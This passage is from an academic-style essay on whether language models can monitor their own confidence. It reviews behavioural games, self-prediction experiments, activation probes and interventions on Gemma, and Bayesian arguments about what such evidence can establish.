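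The exception was MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which some pairs of models had a τ above 0.3. The association appeared mainly in pairs of one reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and one ordinary model. It was not statistically significant in pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary ones. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it and reported the outcome.

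Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because their definition excludes trying the problem. But Hampton's example of a private signal, trying to recall the title of Skinner's first book, also involves an attempt. A reasoning model that attempts a problem likewise gets information about its own performance, even if it uses no special faculty of self-knowledge.

In another test, the researchers asked one model per benchmark the same yes-or-no questions 20 times and compared how well its share of yeses and the share of all the models that had said yes predicted its success. On MATH, GPT-4o's own answers predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.63, and the consensus did so with 0.74. The consensus also predicted better on four other benchmarks and about equally well on the sixth. This doesn't prove that the models lack private information, since averaging many judges removes much of their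 individual error. A simple program that counted features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait", also predicted success better than the model's own yes or no on three benchmarks. So a model's text can contain signs of uncertainty that its final answer doesn't reflect.

The study is an unreviewed preprint, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. Its method could also miss a real ability, because a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both answer yes, and the data would not show the difference. The results are good evidence that plain yes-or-no statements carried little information about what distinguished one model's knowledge from another's, but weaker evidence that the models had no such information to report.

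### Games adapted from animal research

One way to look for information that models don't report is to test them without asking about their confidence, as researchers must do with animals. Ackerman (2025) tested models with two games in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. It first sees how the teammate did on 50 other questions. If the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it should pass those questions to the teammate. The question sets covered difficult scientific problems and obscure facts, and each had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

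Ackerman had also tested the models on the questions without the game. For some models, he could see how they had spread their probability over the options. He measured this spread by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives one option 97% and each of the other three 1%, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it gives each option 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. High entropy means the model spread its probability fairly evenly across the options.

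A model could also delegate because a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's topic, length and symbols, experts' ratings of its difficulty, and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models' decisions were still related to whether they had answered correctly before, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. The relation to entropy was stronger, reaching almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

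The models used this information poorly. Visible features of the question often influenced their decisions at least as much, and nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5 points on one set of questions and 9 on another. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, and some models showed the same tendency even when the teammate had a perfect record.

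Ackerman also addressed response competition, the possibility that a model delegates just because no answer is clearly stronger than the others. In another version, the model had to choose whether to delegate before it could answer, as Hampton's monkeys did. The relation to entropy weakened but did not disappear.

When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their answers depended more on visible features, and usually less on entropy, than their decisions in the game did. This may help explain why his results differ from those of Moran and Whiting, who relied on what models said. Another possibility is that his controls, which mostly measure how hard a question is for people, missed the scale of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found language models share. A model might delegate questions that are hard for language models in general, and its own entropy would tend to be high on those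 questions too. Adding other models' entropy on the same questions to the controls would test this.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test, but not its old answer. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that the old answer was wrong and that it must choose another. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so to get a baseline, Ackerman instead tells them that their response was "lost in transmission" and asks them to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers after this neutral message and 50% in the game, its score is (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.375. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1.

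Most of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman checked whether the models might be choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that fitted none of these explanations. When they changed an answer, for instance, they switched to their earlier second choice more often than chance would predict.

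This result suggests that the models used information about their own answers, but perhaps in a simple way. A process that suppresses whichever option is strongest would also tend to produce the second choice. It would work best when the first choice had only a small lead, which fits Ackerman's finding that models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. Nobody has yet given people the same games, so we don't know how well they would do.

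### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

If a model has private signals about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the first model's behaviour.

1. They gave model M1 many prompts and recorded its responses.
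2. They trained M1 to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your output?", without first writing out the response.
3. They trained another model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour.
4. They tested both on new kinds of prompt. If M1 predicts M1 better, it probably has information that the examples did not give M2.

M1 was better than M2 at predicting M1's behavior. When M1 was a Llama 3 model and M2 was GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, M1's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate. Binder and colleagues also report that M1's predictions were better calibrated, and that a shortage of training examples did not explain M2's disadvantage.

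Another experiment resembles the idea of disrupting agent A's memory. Binder and colleagues trained M1 further to change its behaviour, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. M1 still predicted its new behaviour well. If it had relied on a stored description of its old behaviour, it should have kept predicting that behaviour.

The ability was narrow and depended on training. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 33% to 49%. The models struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories, and they did not get better at related tasks that require self-knowledge.

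These experiments test whether a model can predict its own responses. They show that a trained model can use private information about those responses, which makes private information about its accuracy more plausible, but they do not test for the latter. A model could predict perfectly that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia without any information that this answer is wrong.

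### How strict should the test be?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that claims of introspection in language models have gone beyond the evidence. They set two conditions for introspection: a self-report must depend on information that the input alone does not supply, and the model must represent its own internal state as such, instead of merely responding to it.

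Singh and colleagues tested two lines of research on models' activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it works. In one, researchers give a model sentences with labels calculated from its activations, and the model learns to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that received only the input words did as well as the model or better. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. The model's success with the original labels therefore did not require access to its activations.

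In the other line of research, experimenters add a concept directly to a model's activations and ask whether it notices the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed able to detect tampering with their activations often reported it on these trials too. They still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when they could choose "the text was manipulated" as an answer. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

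Commenting on Binder and colleagues' results, Singh and colleagues say that a model predicting its own response could be running through its usual processing and reading off the result. That would satisfy their first condition but not their second. They did not test Ackerman's games or confidence reports, and they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

The same objection applies to the Delegate Game. Like the simulated rat, a model that followed a rule of delegating whenever its probabilities were widely spread would use private information without representing it as its own uncertainty. Proust's procedural metacognition might include such a rule, but Singh and colleagues explicitly adopt a stricter idea of introspection.

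Singh and colleagues' stricter condition is also hard to test from outside. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be as reliable as those of a system that really monitored itself. They therefore ask for experiments in which the two would behave differently, and for evidence about how the model works inside.

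## Can evidence from inside a system settle the question?

Agents A and B gave identical confidence reports in the quiz, although A relied on how strongly it retrieved each answer and B on the topic label. An engineer who looked inside them for a signal that varies with retrieval strength might find one in both. B also has to retrieve its answers, so something inside it may track how well the search went, even if B doesn't use this when it states its confidence.

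Information can therefore be decodable without being used. Researchers decode it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a system's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the system uses it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the report changes too. If the engineer weakened only the retrieval signal, A's reported confidence on a familiar question would drop from 90% to 60%, while B's would stay at 90%.

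A model's activations can carry much more information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated close to full confidence on almost 98% of them, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). A probe that read the model's activations at the last token of the answer reached 0.84. The probe had the advantage of training on 2,000 other questions, from which it learned which activations go with right answers. Still, most of the information it found was evidently missing from the model's stated confidence.

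### Where Gemma's stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened on Gemma 3 27B, a larger model of the same family. (They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.) They asked whether the model computes its confidence only on request, or automatically when it answers, so that it can retrieve the result later. They also asked whether its confidence merely reflects the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or involves some further evaluation.

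The model first answered trivia questions. It then saw each question again with its answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71, so its confidence carried some information about whether its answers were correct.

This model has 62 layers. At each layer, every token has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers used this to test when the model computes its confidence, focusing on the line break immediately after the answer. The request for a confidence level comes later, so the activations at the line break can't depend on it. If a signal there affects the stated confidence, the model must have started to assess the answer before it reached the request.

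The first intervention was steering. The researchers took the 25 answers with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon before the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 30 to 35, but had no effect at the token right after the line break. All 50 answers were correct, so the two groups can't simply differ in whether the answers were right.

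In the second intervention, patching, the researchers replaced the answer with an average of other answers, so the model no longer had information about the specific answer it was judging. Its confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none.

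Patching does not show whether the line break holds a judgement of the answer or just a copy of it, so the researchers swapped its activations between questions. Replacing the line break's activations for a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one lowered the model's confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had smaller effects. The question and answer text stayed the same, so a mere copy of another answer would not easily explain why confidence moved towards the level of the answer that supplied the activations.

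Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a confidence level from 0 to 9.

| Blocked path | Confidence reports that changed |
|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10% |
| From the token after the line break to the final colon (control) | about 10% |
| From the line break to the final colon | up to 21% |
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% |

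The last path mattered most in layers 22 to 28, and the one before it mattered most in layers 30 to 36. Information about the answer therefore seems to reach the line break first and the final colon later. The model does not seem to compute its confidence from scratch at the colon, directly from the question and answer.

This is good evidence that the route exists, but it doesn't show that it is the only one. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon left about four in five reports unchanged. In the longer prompt, which lists all ten confidence levels, blocking that path had no effect, probably because information can also travel through the many words in between. When the researchers prevented every later token from reading the answer, 70% of reports changed. When they let only the line break read it, 40% changed, so other tokens must normally contribute too. Kumaran and colleagues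 describe storage and later retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied and allow that others may overlap with it.

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probability, but it predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for average token probability. Some of the additional information at the line break may influence confidence without being a good guide to whether the answer is correct.

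The researchers did not test what happens if someone tells the model to sound confident or uncertain. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when they imitated an expert instead of a layman. Imitating an expert might change the signal at the line break, or it might change only how the model turns that signal into words.

### Is the model evaluating itself?

Kumaran and colleagues call the process "self-evaluation", but they describe a judgement of how well an answer fits a question. A teacher makes the same kind of judgement when she marks a pupil's work, using her own knowledge without evaluating herself.

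This concern is hard to dismiss because, in their method, the model read its answers as text. They point out that a model's activations depend only on the text so far, so reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it in the same context. This justifies the method, but it also means that the activations and the stated confidence would have been identical if someone else had written the same words. The only thing in the experiment that ties the judgement to the model's own answering is a sentence telling the model that it had given the answer earlier.

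The interventions would also work on agent B. Something inside B must represent whether a topic is familiar, and steering or swapping that state would change its confidence from 90% to 60%. So interventions can locate the signal that drives a report without showing whether that signal is private or an internal copy of a public cue. Gemma's confidence depends on the answer as well as the topic, but an outsider can read the answer too.

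A follow-up study comes closer to testing whether the word "self" applies. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to judge whether answers were correct. They had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions: a plausible one, an obviously wrong one and one from an unrelated subject. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer".

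| Wrong answer | Gemma accepted it as correct |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| Plausible, from GPT-4o | 31% |
| Obviously wrong, from GPT-4o | 11% |
| Unrelated, from GPT-4o | 2% |

Gemma can clearly evaluate answers it did not write, and it seems to use much the same signal for them as for its own. A probe trained on the line break after Gemma's own answers predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's obviously wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84. Both results suggest that Gemma has a general ability to check answers, including its own.

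Gemma is more tolerant of its own mistakes than of GPT-4o's. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this in one passage to a bias towards self-generated answers and in another to the difficulty of spotting those errors. Their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because Gemma's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, whereas it had answered most of the questions correctly before it saw GPT-4o's wrong answers to them. The label on the answers also changed with their author. A cleaner test would present the same wrong answers twice, once labelled as the model's own and once as the candidate's.

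Some of the evidence points to information about this particular model's knowledge. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it. Even after they controlled for this estimate, the line break helped predict whether Gemma would change its answer and whether its second answer would be right, so the signal reflects more than the question's difficulty for Gemma. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, the line break predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52.

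An AUROC of 0.61 is modest, and another model's activations might predict Gemma's corrections equally well. Researchers could check this by giving a second model the same questions and answers, then training a probe on its activations to predict whether Gemma succeeds in correcting them. Binder and colleagues used a similar comparison for self-prediction. If Gemma's own activations predicted its success better, they would contain information about Gemma that the second model's activations lack.

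Interventions at the token just before the answer, where Gemma selects the answer's first word, had no effect on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a second-order model, in which confidence comes from a further evaluation of the answer. But a judgement that is independent of how the model produced the answer looks less like monitoring of that process. A psychologist who tries to recall the title of Skinner's first book can notice how the search goes. If she reads a title she wrote down yesterday and asks herself whether it sounds right, she is checking the result of yesterday's search without observing the search itself. The researchers leave open whether Gemma's process is introspection in a stronger sense.

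### Signals that the stated number leaves out

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that what a model says about its confidence is largely separate from what it registers about its accuracy. They studied three models smaller than Gemma 3 27B. One probe learned to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another learned to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations, and can be thought of as a direction in space. The similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

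$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between the two probes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Activations in this model consist of 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The two probes were therefore hardly more alike than two random directions.

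Directions at right angles can still carry signals that rise and fall together. Suppose one number in the activations tracks accuracy and another tracks stated confidence. The two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. But if both numbers are high on easy questions and low on hard ones, stated confidence will still follow accuracy closely. To find out whether the signals are related, researchers have to correlate the two readings across questions.

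The two probes also used activations from different prompts. The accuracy probe's prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and the confidence probe's prompt asked it only to rate its confidence. Miao and Ungar also compared directions within a single prompt, by subtracting average activations. The cosine rose to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it both rated its confidence and solved the problem. The relationship between the directions therefore depends heavily on the task. These results need not conflict with the findings on Gemma, because a model that rates its confidence before answering has no answer to evaluate yet.

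The most practical result is that the information in a model's activations can be used to correct its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar used the probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each mathematics problem, then steered the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The method resembles the outsider's table that corrected agent C, except that the outsider now reads and changes the agent's internal activity. The low error shows that the activations contained a good guide to accuracy, but not that Mistral would have used this guide without the researchers' steering.

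Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer with the right one and asked for the model's confidence again. Their main analysis used cases in which the model had been confident in the wrong answer and was much less confident in the right one. An evaluator who judges answers by her own beliefs will show the same pattern whenever those beliefs are false, so a model's confidence can draw on its knowledge and still be misplaced.

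The researchers traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. In one model, about 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated at least three-quarters of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The researchers then changed the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. Two versions of this intervention gave the following results for Llama-3.2-3B on one set of factual questions.

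| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Replace activations with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steer activations, at the strength with the best Brier score | 0.063 | 0.146 |

The average gave the better calibration but the worse Brier score. Since the model had already answered, the share of right answers was the same in both cases, so the average probably reduced the model's resolution. Giving every question the same activations in these components makes the confidence reports more alike, which moves the model towards agent D, which always stated its overall success rate. An intervention can therefore remove overconfidence without giving the report any better access to the model's knowledge.

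These findings are compatible with those of Moran and Whiting, who found that stated confidence gives almost no information about which of two models will do better on a question. In some models, such as Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence hardly depends on the signal that a probe can find. In others, it may depend on an internal signal that is much the same in every model, because the models learned from similar texts and treat the same answers as plausible. If confidence is the sum of a shared part and a model-specific part, steering the shared part will change the report just as reliably, so an intervention can succeed even if the model-specific part is close to zero. Moran and Whiting also asked for confidence before the models had answered, when the signal that follows an answer did not yet exist.

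Training may strengthen the connection. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence for each question that matched how many of its ten answers were right. On new questions, its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77, while training on shuffled numbers gave 0.50. But this training method was an unplanned change made after the preregistered version had failed, and the model answered fewer questions correctly afterwards. Like agent B, it may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get right, rather than how to read a signal about the particular answer it is giving.

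### Recording and disturbing the brain

Researchers who study people also have to distinguish the information they can decode from the information a person uses. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people as they judged which of two categories a series of tilted patterns came from. In one condition, the series ran at least four patterns longer than the person had previously needed to decide. The extra patterns made little difference to people's choices but did affect their confidence.

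The recordings contained two representations of the accumulated evidence. One weakened after people had apparently made up their minds, while the other continued to follow the evidence and was related to confidence. The researchers traced the second to the superior parietal and orbitofrontal cortices. This fits the idea that evidence arriving after a choice can change how sure a person is of it, but a recording cannot show that this activity produces the confidence report.

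To test whether confidence depends on something that the choice itself does not need, researchers need to disturb the brain. A change in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with no change in the number of right answers, would be evidence that it does. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported such an effect after magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but Bor and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2017. Brain damage provides another test. In a 2014 study by Fleming and colleagues, patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex showed impaired metacognition in a perceptual task but not in a memory task.

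Balsdon and colleagues conclude from this literature that disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex tends to weaken people's ability to adjust their confidence without abolishing it, and leaves perceptual accuracy largely unaffected. They caution that the results can be hard to replicate and may not extend to memory, and that computing confidence is difficult to separate from the later step of turning it into a response. A patient whose ratings no longer track accuracy may have lost the information or just the ability to express it on a scale.

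A failure to find an effect is also ambiguous. In the error-detection study, replacing the line break's activations with an average did not reduce Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Doing the same to the last token of the answer in layer 27 reduced d′ from about 1.2 to 0.82, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. The line break carried useful information, but the model could do without it as long as the other token was intact. A brain may have similar backups, so although a failed stimulation experiment removes a reason to think that the region plays a part in confidence, it does not prove that the region plays none.

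The patients' results also complicate comparisons with machines. If damage can impair confidence in perception but spare confidence in memory, people probably do not use exactly the same process for both. A language model might therefore share one of these processes with people but not the other.

### When several circuits fit

Even successful interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several circuit explanations can fit the same network equally well. A circuit explanation is an account of what particular components and connections in a network compute.

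A circuit can be sufficient to produce a network's confidence reports without being necessary. Suppose a network states 90% confidence if at least one of two units is active and 60% otherwise, and that strong retrieval activates both units while weak retrieval activates neither. A circuit with either unit alone reproduces every report, and removing either unit from the full network changes none of them, so each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. Removing both units would reveal the backup, but the experimenter has to think of trying it, and a large network has too many combinations to test them all.

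A single circuit's computation can be equally uncertain. In the dots task with constant noise, steering a unit that tracks confidence would change the reports of both the probability observer and the distance observer, so it would not show which quantity the unit represents. Evidence from inside a system can rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open, but it raises the same question of identifiability.

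How much the choice between competing circuits matters depends on the claim. If every circuit that fits Gemma's behaviour carries information from the answer to the confidence report, we can conclude that its confidence depends on the answer, even if we don't know the exact route. It is harder to show that two systems reach their confidence by the same steps, because researchers must know what each step computes in both systems, and the competing circuits are most likely to differ there.

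## What can behavioural evidence establish, and when is it enough?

Data that fit two processes can still count in favour of one of them. A matching curve favours self-monitoring over topic-reading, for example, to the extent that an agent that monitors itself is more likely to produce it than an agent that reads topics. Bayes' theorem turns this rule into arithmetic. If $M$ is the hypothesis that an agent monitors itself and $T$ the hypothesis that it reads topics, then

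$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{data})}{P(T \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M)}{P(\text{data} \mid T)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the only term that depends on the data. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and an agent's curve would match a person's 60% of the time under self-monitoring and 50% of the time under topic-reading. These numbers are invented, but a small difference is plausible because a topic-reader can produce a good curve in many ways. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a match raises the probability of self-monitoring from 50% to only about 55%.

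The denominator of the fraction is easy to overlook. If we would expect a curve just as much from a topic-reader as from an agent that monitors itself, it is no evidence about which of the two we have, however well it fits self-monitoring. Rong and Peters see a version of this problem in research on human confidence. Many models, including some that differ fundamentally, have strong empirical support, and that support often comes from studies that compared the researchers' favourite model with only one or two alternatives.

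### Teaching the agents something new

A better test would change what agents A and B know without changing the topic labels. In the quiz, both said 90% on familiar questions and 60% on obscure ones. A based its confidence on how strongly it retrieved each answer, while B used the label. Suppose an experimenter picks 100 of the 500 obscure questions at random and teaches both agents the answers until each gets 90% of those questions right. A now retrieves these answers strongly, so its confidence on these questions rises to 90%. B still sees the label "obscure" and says 60%.

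Hampton recommends manipulating a subject's knowledge in this way because the experimenter can then be confident about what the subject knows. The test also resembles what *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls grounding, which requires that changing an internal property change the report that describes it. Accuracy is not enough, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

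The lesson changes the calibration curves only slightly. B now gets 330 of its 500 obscure questions right, so its 60% group is 66% right and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.03. An outsider could easily mistake this for slight underconfidence and correct it by having B say 66% on every obscure question. B's curve would return to the diagonal, but B still couldn't tell which questions it had learned.

The individual questions are much more informative than the matching curve. Suppose that under self-monitoring, confidence would rise on the taught questions, and only on those, 80% of the time. (It might fail to rise if, say, the agent was slow to change the numbers it gives.) Suppose that under topic-reading, the same pattern would appear only 2% of the time, by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 40, which raises the probability of self-monitoring from 50% to about 98%. The result is also about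 98% if we start from the 55% that the matching curve gave us.

But this calculation assumes that there are only two possibilities. A third is that the agent might recognise the questions it was taught and follow the rule "say 90% on anything from the lesson". An observer with the lesson plan could apply this rule equally well. Such an agent would pass the test as often as one that monitors itself. The table shows the results if we give this third possibility a 10% probability before the test.

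| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | 45% | 80% | 80% |
| Topic-reading | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Cue from the lesson | 10% | 80% | 18% |

The test almost eliminates topic-reading, but self-monitoring is still only 4.5 times as likely as the lesson cue. The experimenter could separate these two by teaching another 100 questions in the lesson so badly that accuracy on them stays at 60%. An agent that relied on the lesson cue would say 90% on these too, whereas A would still say 60%. A cue that registers how well the agent learned each answer could also explain A's response, but that cue would be information about the agent's own memory, and using it would be a form of self-monitoring.

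Researchers can change the evidence available to a language model without retraining it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) pairs each question with different subsets of the relevant evidence. The researchers sample several answers for each subset to measure how often the model succeeds, then train it to state that rate. Because the question and the right answer stay the same, any difference in success must come from the evidence. Some subsets contain the same amount of evidence but different pieces, so a model can't do well on those just by noticing the amount. This design rules out a fixed table of questions or a topic label as the source of the model's confidence. However, the evidence is in the prompt, where an outsider could read it too, whereas teaching changes something that only the agent has.

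### Six designs and what each leaves open

Changing what an agent knows is one of several experimental designs that can distinguish self-monitoring from rival explanations. Each design rules out only some of those explanations.

| Design | Result that favours self-monitoring | Rival it excludes | Rival it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers to equally difficult questions | Higher confidence on the ones the agent gets right | Topic and difficulty labels | A finer public cue, or the agent's own response time |
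| Compare the agent's predictions about itself with an outsider's | The agent predicts itself better | Anything the outsider also knows | Doing the task and reading off the result |
| Ask before the test appears | The agent declines tests it would fail | Hesitation over the answers, response competition | Earlier cues, such as the length of a wait |
| Move to a new task without feedback | Confidence still separates right from wrong | Associations with the old stimuli | Habits that carry over, such as distrusting slow answers |
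| Change knowledge but keep the questions | Confidence changes on the affected questions only | Topic labels, fixed tables | A cue left by the change |
| Test where the models' predictions diverge most | A self-monitoring model predicts best | The models that predict badly | Models nobody included |

It is hard to be sure that questions are equally difficult in every respect an observer could notice. Smith's group came close in a 1998 memory experiment that Hampton describes. Monkeys saw a list of four shapes and then judged whether a test shape had been on it. They remembered the first and last shapes best, and most often declined tests on shapes from the middle of the list or shapes that had not appeared. The experimenters assigned 101 shapes to the positions at random, so nothing on the screen marked a test as hard. But the monkeys could still have relied on how slowly they responded.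 One of them often declined shapes that were not on the list, although he was very accurate on those. If he was also slow on them, his refusals probably depended on his response time rather than his memory.

An agent may predict itself better than another model does for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, such as the other model being less able or having seen less. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, proposed by Song and others in 2025, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This excludes cases where the outsider had too little computing power to work out the answer.

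Experiments designed to make models' predictions diverge depend on which models researchers include and how they measure divergence. Rong and Peters put the confidence predictions of their four models on a common scale. For each pair of models, they divided the difference in average confidence by the spread, then chose the stimuli with the largest total over all six pairs. A large total can come mostly from one model that differs from all the others, so these stimuli may not separate a particular pair well. Someone who wants to know whether an agent monitors itself or reads a particular cue would do better to choose stimuli that maximise the difference between those two models.

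### Can behaviour ever be enough?

Clever Hans is an encouraging example of what behavioural evidence can establish. Hans was a Berlin horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and Hampton says that animal researchers probably all fear another case like his. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. Pfungst worked this out entirely from behaviour, by varying what information the horse had.

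Ackerman takes a similar approach to language models. He bases his case for limited metacognition on what the models do in his games, and uses their token probabilities only as supporting evidence that a suitable internal signal exists. One could add that we attribute metacognition to other people almost entirely because of what they say and do, and that it is unclear why such evidence would be enough for people but never for language models.

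The usual reply is that we have other reasons in the colleague's case, since she has a brain like ours and we know what it is like to be unsure. Singh and colleagues add an argument about what success on a test shows. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. It reads them even when it labels a film review as positive, which nobody would call introspection. They compare introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. They want to know whether language models do this too, so they ask for evidence from inside the model as well as better experiments. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that accurate behaviour often can't establish introspection without mechanistic evidence.

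The two sides partly defend different claims. Behaviour can give strong evidence that an agent uses private signals, as the teaching test does once a control has excluded the lesson cue. It gives weaker evidence that the agent represents its uncertainty as its own, which is what Singh and colleagues require. They note that on some accounts, people know their own minds only by inference, or answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model could more easily meet the standards these accounts set, and behaviour might then be enough to show that it did.

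An appeal to simplicity may not settle what the experiments leave open, because people who make this appeal often disagree about what simplicity means. A single ability to monitor one's own uncertainty would explain a monkey's success in many different tasks, whereas a sceptic may need hesitation to explain one result and response competition to explain another. Self-monitoring is therefore simpler if we count explanations. But the sceptic can answer that animals hesitate and learn from rewards anyway, so her explanation adds no new ability. Hampton similarly writes that private mechanisms might require us to extend our understanding of what animals perceive.

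In the arithmetic above, simplicity affects only the starting probabilities. Someone who thinks topic-reading is much simpler might give self-monitoring a starting probability of 10%. A matching curve would raise that to 12%, while the teaching test, with its likelihood ratio of 40, would raise the original 10% to 82%. The same test would take someone who started at 50% to 98%. So a good experiment can bring people who disagree about simplicity fairly close together, whereas a matching curve barely changes their views.

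Several imperfect tests can together give stronger evidence than any one of them, provided they don't share a weakness. If three results are each twice as likely under self-monitoring as under topic-reading, and are independent given either explanation, together they multiply the odds of self-monitoring by eight, raising its probability from 50% to 89%. But an agent could pass all three tests by distrusting its slow answers, and the results would then not distinguish this habit from a more direct sense of its own uncertainty. Hampton finds that research on animals provides converging evidence for metacognition in the broad sense of adaptive control, but much less clear evidence for any particular mechanism.

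Tests with different weaknesses are worth more than repetitions of one test. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* derives several different predictions from the hypothesis that a model already has a weak ability to evaluate its answers and that later training connects this ability to what the model reports. If so, the model's self-evaluations should track its uncertainty before any special training, and the ability should transfer between stating confidence and deciding whether to delegate a question. Training should also make these self-evaluations easier to decode, and intervening on them should change the reports. A model that had only learned to sound suitably confident might meet one of these predictions, but it is hard to see how it would meet them all.

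### When the process doesn't matter

For many purposes, nobody needs to know which process produced a confidence report. Hampton observes that a teacher may be satisfied if her students learn to regulate their studying well, whether they do so by looking at the amount of material or by testing their own memory.

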